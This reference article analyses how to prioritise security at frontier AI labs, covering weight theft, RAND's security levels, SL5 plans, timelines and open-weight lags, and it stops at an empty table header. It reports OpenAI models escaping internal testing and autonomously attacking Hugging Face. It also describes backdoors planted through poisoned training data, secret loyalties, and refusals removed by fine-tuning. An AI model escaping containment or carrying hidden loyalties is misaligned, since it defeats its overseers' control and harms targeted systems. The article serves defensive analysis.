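# How Highly to Rank AI Lab Security: The Beliefs That Decide

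## What lab security protects and what it means to rank it

Lab security is the measures that keep outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing or tampering with an AI developer's models and research. Some are precautions any careful company takes, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and checks on new staff. Others are closer to what intelligence agencies do, such as keeping a model's files on a network with no outside connection. Frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are among the best, have the most to protect.

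People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, mostly agree that AI labs should be hard to steal from. They disagree about how to rank security against other work that needs the same money and people. In an interview collected in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes four lines of work that could improve the odds of a good outcome: alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), standards and monitoring, building a successful and careful lab, and information security. Where security ranks among the four depends on beliefs about AI, rivals and spies, and reasonable people disagree about these.

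### What a frontier lab holds

The most obvious thing to steal is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run and retrain the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND that set the terms for most later discussion, put the file for a frontier model of that time in the terabytes. The file holds the result of everything expensive about building the model. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with the finished model. A thief avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but that is a much smaller secret and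 the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the file.

A lab's second asset is its algorithmic insights, the know-how for building and training models, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these insights. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief a working model immediately, a stolen insight takes time to use and is worth little to anyone without chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Insights are also harder to protect, because some of the most valuable are short enough to slip out in a phone call or a chat at a party, while weights are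 far too large to memorise.

Labs also hold models that the public has never used. Developers run new models internally for testing and for their own research before they sell access, and RAND listed both the research environment and internal deployment among the settings where weights need protection. Such models can be capable of cyberattacks. In a July 2026 case reported in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out after escaping internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A thief who takes an unreleased model may get abilities that nobody outside the lab has, whereas a released model offers roughly what customers can already rent, without the restrictions.

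### Why stolen weights escape the developer's safeguards

Some of a developer's safeguards are in the model's weights, because training has taught the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. Others work only while the model runs on the developer's servers, where filters screen customers' requests, software looks for patterns of abuse, and staff can close accounts. A thief who copies the weights onto private machines escapes this second group immediately. Removing the refusals takes a little more work. The thief has to fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of chosen examples) until it stops refusing.

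The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their users have the same access to the weights that a thief would have. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that these users can fine-tune a model for harmful work, undo its safety training, or delete the code meant to block misuse. But filtering dangerous material out of the training data can hold up against hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. The model may also lose useful abilities as a result. A lab that expects to keep its weights private probably has less reason to accept that loss, so a stolen model could well be easier to adapt for harm than a published one. Once copies of the weights have spread, nobody can recall them.

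As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND did count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, and pointed to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

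Distillation, which the news often confuses with weight theft, means training one model on the outputs of another. This copies part of the model's ability without taking its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers get access as customers, so isolating the weight file doesn't stop them. The remedy is to monitor and limit what customers do. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, it has less to gain by stealing the weights, so guarding them is worth less.

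### Theft and sabotage

An attacker can steal a copy of a lab's model, or sabotage it by secretly altering the model while the lab remains its only holder. Information security specialists call theft a failure of confidentiality and sabotage a failure of integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering further into "model sabotage", which makes a model slower or less capable and which ordinary performance tests tend to catch, and "model subversion", which plants hidden behaviour. That behaviour may be a backdoor, where a trigger phrase switches on something harmful such as writing insecure code. The most advanced form is a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for secret loyalties, though they thought these might come soon. From here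 on, "sabotage" covers both kinds of tampering.

The distinction matters in practice because a saboteur may not need to break in. Labs train on text from the public internet, where an attacker can plant material. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They also describe a lone security researcher who gave users a way past the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by putting text into public code repositories. Measures that make a large file hard to carry away would not have prevented either. Strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes, however, make a model harder to copy and harder to alter.

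### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether a lab is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore defined five classes of attack operation, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind them. It matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it.

| Level | Protection | Matching attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
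|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | OC1: hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals | OC2: individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders | OC3: criminal groups, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access |
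| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading states | OC4: state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | OC5: the handful of operations those states care about most | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built over decades |

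The last two rows, OC4 and OC5, are for state attackers, meaning intelligence services or other bodies with a government's money, staff, time and legal cover. RAND graded operations rather than countries, so the same government appears in both rows. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but OC5 operations only rarely. The security level a lab needs therefore depends on how badly some government wants its model, which depends on what the model can do.

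The wording of the levels weakens towards the top, from "likely" at SL1 to "could plausibly be claimed" at SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed sharply about what it takes to stop a determined state. Higher levels are also more burdensome. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of things a well-run company should do anyway. For algorithmic insights, the top level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' version of the scale includes a ban on remote work, on-site living quarters and limits on travel. A lab can pick different levels for different assets. If it thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its know-how, it can pick a high level for the weights and a modest one for the know-how.

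### Ranking is a question about the next unit of effort

Two people can agree that lab security is important and still disagree about how highly to rank it. Ranking it means asking whether the next unit of money, staff or political effort would reduce catastrophic risk most if it went to security, alignment research, regulation or international agreements. Security can be vital and still rank low, because others already fund it or because additional effort would reduce that risk very little.

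Karnofsky argues for security by saying that almost every story of the future going well includes nobody malicious stealing the weights. If he is right, or even if almost nothing else matters once the weights leak, then security is necessary and therefore important. But a funder also has to know how much safer the next million dollars would make the weights. Labs have commercial reasons to spend on protection themselves, so an outside funder's money counts only for what it adds to that spending.

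Even within security, the most important work may not be the most cost-effective. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society rate areas of AI security on both measures. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance. The top three for cost-effectiveness were an open hub of security resources, specifications for top-tier red-teaming (hiring skilled attackers to test one's defences) and playbooks for responding to incidents. None of these made the top ten for importance. The results should be read with some caution because several of the authors work for a firm that sells red-teaming, a conflict the paper discloses and RAND's reviewers had to consider. The exercise also compared security projects only with one another, so it can't be used to rank security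 relative to alignment research.

The rank can also depend on whether the added resource is people or money. Karnofsky thought that demand for security specialists far exceeded supply. If so, one more good engineer may achieve more than extra funding equal to their salary. The rank also depends on a lab's current security level. Moving from SL1 to SL2 is cheap and fixes common weaknesses, while moving from SL4 to SL5 may take years and new kinds of hardware.

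### What makes a belief a crux

Here, a belief is a crux for someone if changing it, while holding their other beliefs fixed, would change how highly they rank lab security. Arguing about a belief that isn't a crux won't settle the ranking, even if the belief is alarming.

An early exchange on the subject illustrates the test. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim urged people concerned with AI risk to prioritise security, because state hackers would probably target any lab close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). One reader replied that guarding against states was extremely hard but not especially relevant, because little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another called security vitally important but saw little hope of achieving it against hostile states. Both replies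 weigh against ranking security highly, for unrelated reasons. Proof that defences can hold off a state would probably change the second reader's view a lot and the first's hardly at all, because the first reader's crux is whether theft makes much difference to who builds what.

Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a third case, suggesting that even a theft costing a billion dollars would be a trivial expense for a government. Karnofsky answered that security is a matter of degree. A hard target forces the thief to take more risks and spend more months, the thief may botch the attempt, and by the time it succeeds the lab may have a better system. On that view, a programme that only delays the theft still has value, so it isn't enough to ask whether a state can be stopped. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a few months make no difference.

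### A formula for keeping the beliefs apart

Arguments about security tend to slide from one of these beliefs to another in mid-sentence. The formula below is this reference's own aid for keeping them separate, and comes from none of the literature it draws on:

V = p × d × (m × s × v + h) − c

V is the value of a security programme, measured as the amount of catastrophic risk it removes. The product p × d is the chance that the programme prevents a theft that would otherwise have happened. The bracket is the harm that such a theft would have done. Each symbol answers to a different belief:

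- p is the chance of a successful theft without the programme. Beliefs about how soon models become worth a major operation set it, along with beliefs about how well labs already protect themselves.
- d is the share of that chance the programme removes in time. It depends on whether defences can stop or delay a state attacker, and on whether they can be ready before the dangerous models are.
- m is the number of months of lead that a theft would erase, where a lead is the time a developer has before a named rival reaches the same capability, and the rival here is the thief. Beliefs about what a thief gains set it, and so do beliefs about open-weight models, since nobody gains much by stealing what is nearly available for free.
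- s is the share of those months that the leader spends on safety, by slowing down or doing safety work instead of pulling further ahead. The belief behind it is a judgement of the leader's character and incentives.
- v is the cut in catastrophic risk from each month so spent. It is high for someone who thinks alignment is a technical problem that yields to time, and low for someone who thinks it is either easy or hopeless.
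- h is the harm from extra holders of the model, whatever the leader does with its lead: a government that turns the model into a weapon, or a careless group that runs it without safeguards. Beliefs about what a thief can do with the weights set this too.
- c stands for the costs, in the same units of risk. It includes safety research that runs slower behind locked doors and any added race pressure, and beliefs about how security affects the race between developers set most of it.

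The budget is not part of c. We rank security by dividing V by the money, staff or political effort the programme uses, and comparing the result with the same figure for alignment research or a treaty campaign.

RAND's feasibility scores each concern a single operation, but p has to cover every attempt by every attacker. If each of twenty independent attempts had a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be close to nine in ten. The value of d depends on the weakest path, not the average one. RAND found 38 routes to a model's weights and warned that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. An expensive programme that overlooks a poorly guarded second copy of the weights may therefore have a d near zero.

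Because p, d and the bracket are multiplied together, one value near zero can make the product small even when the others are high. Someone may be certain that spies are coming and that a stolen model would be a disaster, yet rank security low because they think no programme would stop the spies. If d is zero, V is −c, which is worse than doing nothing. The multiplication also determines which beliefs can be cruxes for a given person. Each unit of change in d changes V by p × (m × s × v + h), so a person who puts the bracket near zero has little reason to care whether defences work. A programme is worth having only if d is greater than c ÷ (p × (m × s × v + h)), the point at which V is zero. If that figure is above 1, even a perfect defence would do more harm than good.

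The terms inside the bracket are added together, so a common argument against security eliminates only one of them. If a critic expects the leader to race ahead regardless, s is zero and so is m × s × v, but h remains. Security can still rank high for that critic if a second holder of the model is dangerous enough. The sign of h is also open to argument. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when broadly useful insights spread, and a person who fears one company's monopoly more than a rival's copy could give h a negative value.

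The formula also leaves out connections between its terms. Better open-weight models lower both m and h, and pushing d towards 1 requires the upper security levels, where c climbs fastest. The formula covers only theft. Someone whose main fear is a secret loyalty planted in the leading model would need to add a separate term for sabotage, because that harm does not shrink when the lead is short or when similar models are free to download.

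## How soon dangerous AI arrives and how long security takes

Timelines, or beliefs about how soon AI will reach a given level of capability, can raise or lower the rank of lab security. If dangerous models arrive soon, spies have reason to attack soon, so the chance of a theft (p) rises. But labs also have less time to build defences, so a security programme removes less of that chance (d). If dangerous models are decades away, labs have time to build very strong defences. But rivals also have decades to catch up through their own work, and a theft does little harm to a leader that has hardly any lead.

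One way to judge the timing is to compare the date a lab first has a model worth a state's best effort to steal (an OC5 operation) with the date the lab has the matching protection, SL5, running. That protection is useful against a rival only until the rival reaches the same capability without stealing.

### When a model becomes worth a state's best effort

No test marks the date when dangerous AI arrives, but a reasonable candidate is the point at which AI can do most AI research by itself, because a thief would then get a research workforce as well as a product. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take a lab approaching that point as their main use case. They expect a frontier model's value to come increasingly from research inside the lab, more than from paying customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) supports an earlier date. It argues that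 recent models may already hack as well as some of the most sophisticated attackers, and that the riskiest internal models need protection against at least OC4 operations now.

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If that pace held, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) by around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by around October 2028. These dates are a simple extrapolation,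 and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Data from inside the labs are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents finished, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

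In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a sceptic of the short forecasts, compared extrapolations of METR's benchmark with what OpenAI and Google report about real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and for OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. This is a good reason not to take a date directly from METR's chart, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since OpenAI's own success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

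AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of what it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

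The assessment still led forecasters to shorten their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to *Research acceleration: The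 view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026).

Other forecasts range from next year to mid-century. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) chose 2047. But that panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results, and it was forecasting AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. AI could automate AI research well before it reaches that level, so a person can accept either median and still expect a model worth stealing this decade.

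### What SL5 still needs

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. It said the missing measures might take five years to develop and deploy, or until 2029, but offered that figure only as an illustration. It doubted that the work would happen at all unless someone actively asked for it. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish repeated the five-year figure and said he hoped someone would prove it wrong. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

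The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from frontier labs, is the most organised attempt to bring the date forward. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. That target may already be slipping, since in May 2025 the group's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gave the goal as three years, and preferably less, which would have meant mid-2028 at the latest. She also thought the main infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years.

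The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 shows how much work remains, though it covers only the measures that labs must plan years ahead. A lab would keep its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying out a very large file would be impractically slow. The rooms would need shielding against electromagnetic leaks, and no one would be allowed in them alone.

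The chips may be the hardest part to speed up. AI chips would have to keep the computer that hosts them from reading their memory, encrypt their traffic with one another, and resist physical tampering. Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. A lab could instead run only bundles of operations that it has checked in advance, which avoids waiting for the chipmaker but makes the lab's own software more complicated.

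Other requirements have no known solution yet. The standard requires labs to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. If those links cannot be secured, labs may be unable to train one model across several sites. The draft also has no measures specific to misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend), though many of its defences would help.

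According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is already working with frontier labs on prototypes of mock SL5 data centres. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to SL5. Still, the SL5 Task Force judged in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 would probably not arrive before automated AI research.

Labs' progress so far gives little reason to expect them to beat the schedule. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at about SL3 in 2026, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on some systems and limits outgoing data, although it enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Both estimates are informed judgements from outside the labs. If they are right, labs have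 moved up less than one level in about two years, and the higher levels are harder to reach.

### What the companies have committed to

A 2029 date for SL5 assumes that some lab decides to adopt it, but the companies' published safety policies mostly set lower security targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic's standard for its then-current class of models covered criminals, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not state operations aimed at Anthropic in particular. The company expected to need a higher standard that would stop state-level theft of weights, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The reviewers gave Anthropic 10% on whether its risk thresholds had matching numerical targets for containment. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

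In 2025, the highest security level in Google DeepMind's framework was roughly SL4, which it recommended for AI that does AI research mostly without human involvement. OpenAI's framework requires extra security for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company uses them only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details of these measures vague or missing. In 2025, all three policies also allowed a company to do less if its rivals did not take similar precautions.

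Ladish thought commercial incentives might take some labs as far as SL4, but not to SL5. If labs plan to stop at SL4, they may never reach SL5. Outside effort could then add more than it would if labs were going to do the work anyway, but only if outsiders can get labs to accept the cost.

Government commitments may fill part of the gap. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards include protection against theft, auditors could give outsiders their first regular view of how secure the labs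 are. But the standards cannot by themselves put new chips or buildings in place by 2028.

### A worked example with dates

Suppose OpenAI meets its target and has an automated AI researcher in March 2028, and that this is the first model worth a state's best effort to steal. Suppose also that the option of SL5 is ready at the end of 2028 and takes six months to switch on, so SL5 is running in June 2029. RAND's illustrative figure of five years gives about the same date. If a rival would match the model by March 2029 without stealing anything, the leader would have no SL5 protection during its one-year lead, when the rival would have reason to steal the model.

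The table varies these assumptions. Months in which the leader is ahead are "exposed" if it lacks SL5 and "protected" if it has it.

| Case | Model worth stealing | SL5 running | Rival catches up unaided | Months exposed | Months protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher in 2027 | July 2027 | June 2029 | July 2028 | 12 | 0 |
| OpenAI meets its target | March 2028 | June 2029 | March 2029 | 12 | 0 |
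| The same, with SL5 nine months sooner | March 2028 | September 2028 | March 2029 | 6 | 6 |
| Slower AI progress | January 2032 | June 2029 | January 2033 | 0 | 12 |
| Much slower progress, close rivals | January 2040 | June 2029 | April 2040 | 0 | 3 |

SL5 helps most if dangerous AI arrives late enough for the defences to be ready but early enough for the leader still to be well ahead. A late arrival doesn't necessarily mean that rivals will be close behind. If the leader in 2040 were two years ahead, SL5 would protect that whole lead.

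A funder cares about the effect of additional work, which follows a different pattern. If OpenAI meets its target, finishing SL5 up to three months sooner gains nothing, because the rival will still have caught up by then. Each month saved beyond that protects one more month of lead. In the 2027 case, the programme would have to finish more than eleven months sooner to protect any of the lead. In the two slow cases, SL5 is ready well before anyone needs it, so finishing sooner adds nothing. A small speed-up helps only when SL5 would otherwise arrive during the leader's lead.

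Few people are certain enough about timelines to choose one row. Someone might think the model worth stealing is equally likely to arrive in any month of the ten years from January 2027, with a rival always twelve months behind. There is then a 10% chance that June 2029 falls within the leader's lead, so finishing SL5 a month sooner protects a tenth of a month on average. For someone who puts half their probability on the year before June 2029, the same work protects half a month, five times as much. So two people who agree about spies and rivals can still value the programme very differently.

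In this example, even if everything were ready in time, a lab that waited until March 2028 to choose SL5 would spend the next six months, half its lead, switching it on. To be protected from the first day it had the model, the lab would have to choose SL5 in September 2027, and the restrictions would slow its work before the model arrived.

The table leaves out several things that would make security look better. It includes only one rival, but a terrorist group or a smaller state might never build such a model unaided, so protection against them stays useful after the rival catches up. Lower security levels also stop some thieves and delay others. Finally, the table gives every month of lead the same value, whenever it comes. If AI doubles the leader's pace of research, a twelve-month lead equals two years of progress at the old pace, though a thief who steals the automated researcher gets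 some of that speed-up too.

### If rivals will have the same AI within a year

One argument holds that short timelines limit what even perfect security can achieve. It runs as follows:

1. AI that can automate AI research may arrive within a few years, without any crucial secret that only one company holds.
2. In that case other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, will build the same thing within about a year of the leader, even if nobody steals anything.
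3. So a leader with perfect security keeps the technology to itself for only about a year.
4. For things to go well after that, the spread of such AI must be safe, or someone must use the year to stop the other developers, or the few groups that have it must all be secure and something must later keep it from spreading further.

The argument is strongest against the idea that one well-guarded lab is enough. If the leader keeps its weights safe but several less careful companies reach the same capability, a terrorist group can steal from one of them. The argument is weaker as a reason to rank security low, because the possible good outcomes have different implications for security.

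If the spread of such AI is safe, things go well, but security contributes little to that outcome. The harm from extra holders (h in the formula) would be close to zero, and a theft would matter mainly because it would reduce the leader's advantage.

Security matters a great deal if someone has to stop the other developers. The US government might close or merge rival projects, or the leader might buy its competitors. Either would take time, and a theft on the first day would leave none. The value of the protected year therefore depends on the chance that someone acts. On this count, a person who puts that chance at 60% should value the year six times as highly as a person who puts it at 10%. Work on regulation or treaties that raises the chance also makes security more valuable, so a funder who ranks policy work and security as simple alternatives will miss part of the benefit of each.

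If the outcome depends on a few secure holders, the weakest holder's defences matter more than any other lab's. That favours work every developer can use, such as shared standards and better chips, over further securing the leading lab. Defences that top states can still beat are also useful in this case. A major government that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so keeping out everyone except a few such governments might still limit the number of holders.

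The list of good outcomes also seems incomplete. The leader could spend the year learning how to make such AI safe and share its methods with the developers behind it. The leader would have to do the work and rivals would have to adopt the methods, but they would not have to stop. The argument also depends on rivals being only a year behind, which is an empirical question, and the gap could change.

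Thiergart offers sabotage as another reason to care about security when rivals are close. As AI starts to speed up its own development, a few weeks of disruption could put a developer permanently behind, so closely matched rivals have more reason to damage each other's models. Someone convinced that theft will soon be pointless could therefore still rank security highly, but would spend more of the budget on protecting models from tampering.

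### Whether to start early regardless of timelines

Supporters of SL5 argue that a lab should start on it now, even if the lab's timelines make that seem too early or too late. Chips and buildings take years, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will not have it in time. Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on the slow items and leave most ordinary controls for later versions.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. Someone certain that the decisive model will arrive in July 2027 should not spend much on chips for 2029, unless they expect protection to matter long after rivals catch up. If they were instead certain it would arrive in 2050, they could wait, and would probably build better defences for less money later. The reply works for people who are unsure or whose timelines are in between, which should be most people given how widely the forecasts differ.

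Preparing for SL5 also burdens a lab much less than operating under it. The heaviest burdens, such as slower experiments and less access to models, begin when the lab switches SL5 on. Before then, the lab pays for design work, construction and negotiations with chipmakers. In the formula, c stays fairly low during preparation, so preparing can make sense even for someone who doubts that a lab should ever use SL5. But preparation only protects a lab that goes on to switch SL5 on, so its value depends on the chance that the lab would accept the slowdown when SL5 was needed.

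People who expect dangerous AI very soon have better options than pursuing SL5. RAND listed measures that labs had not fully implemented in 2024, most of which it thought feasible within about a year. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. These measures would fall short of SL5, but a lab could have them in place by the end of 2027.

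AI models that write and check code well could shorten the software part of SL5, but a building would still need permits and construction, and a new chip would still need a factory. A lab that expects this help should start with the buildings, chip features and staff vetting, and leave more of the software until later. It would need to be fairly confident that the help will arrive before spies target the lab.

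## How far leading models are ahead of open ones

The longer a rival would need to match the leading AI lab, the more of a lead security can protect. Public evidence suggests that a rival would need much less than a year. In December 2026 the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best commercial model had three months earlier. Guarding a model seems to achieve little if an equally good one will soon be free. How much this lowers the rank of lab security depends on which rival is being considered and on what can happen in a few months.

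### Leads over open models, closed rivals and other states

Calling a lab "three months ahead" could refer to any of three leads. The lead over open-weight models is the time until anyone can download the same capability. It matters most for the threat from terrorists, criminals and small states, because they can't build a frontier model themselves. The lead over the nearest closed rival, a company that sells access but keeps its weights private, matters most for the pressure to race. The lead over a rival state's best developer, usually China's in the case of American labs, matters most for the balance of power between governments.

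The top model's lead over its nearest closed rival is often too small to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.3. Google passed both two weeks later with 156.6, and OpenAI passed Google two weeks after that with 157.7. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so none of the three companies was clearly ahead.

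The lead over open models also limits the other two leads. Once a model is free to download, Chinese companies and rival American labs with enough chips can use it, even if they couldn't have built it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open model Kimi K3. A government could easily get that many, but a small group would struggle to. The small group wouldn't have to wait very long for a model it could run, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

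### The argument from a small lead

The case for ranking security lower runs as follows:

1. An open-weight model will match today's leading model within a few months.
2. After that, anyone can download the capability, so having stolen it is no longer an advantage.
3. Security therefore keeps the capability from a thief for a few months at most.
4. A few months make little difference to the chance of a catastrophe.

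If all four are true, even perfect protection prevents little harm. In the formula, a three-month lead limits m, the months of lead a theft erases, to at most three. It also shrinks h, the harm from extra holders of the model, because the theft adds holders only until the open model arrives.

The measurements below mainly help estimate how long it takes for an open model to match a stolen model's scores. They don't show whether an open model with the same score can fully replace the stolen one, or whether a few months matter, which depends partly on what the leader does in that time and partly on what everyone else does.

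### How a test score becomes a number of months

To convert a gap in scores into a lag in time, Epoch AI takes the best open model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better. The lag is the time between those two dates. Epoch repeats this for every day in a period and averages the results.

The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts the open model as caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these resamples. Under this lenient rule, the lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score.

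Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method and a different index, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. A lag measured on release day will therefore look shorter than an average over time.

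Both methods measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, but a lab deciding whether to guard its model needs to know how long open models will take to match it. The two periods are equal only if progress is steady. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index. Kimi's lag would have been 93 days whether Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400, but open models would take longer to reach 400. The two periods may differ now, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, above what an earlier trend had predicted.

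### What the measurements show

Several other groups have measured the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers software, science and mathematics. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a hacking version of Epoch's index to the later GLM-5.3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has an interest in finding a small gap.

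| Source | Date | What it compared with the closed or US frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
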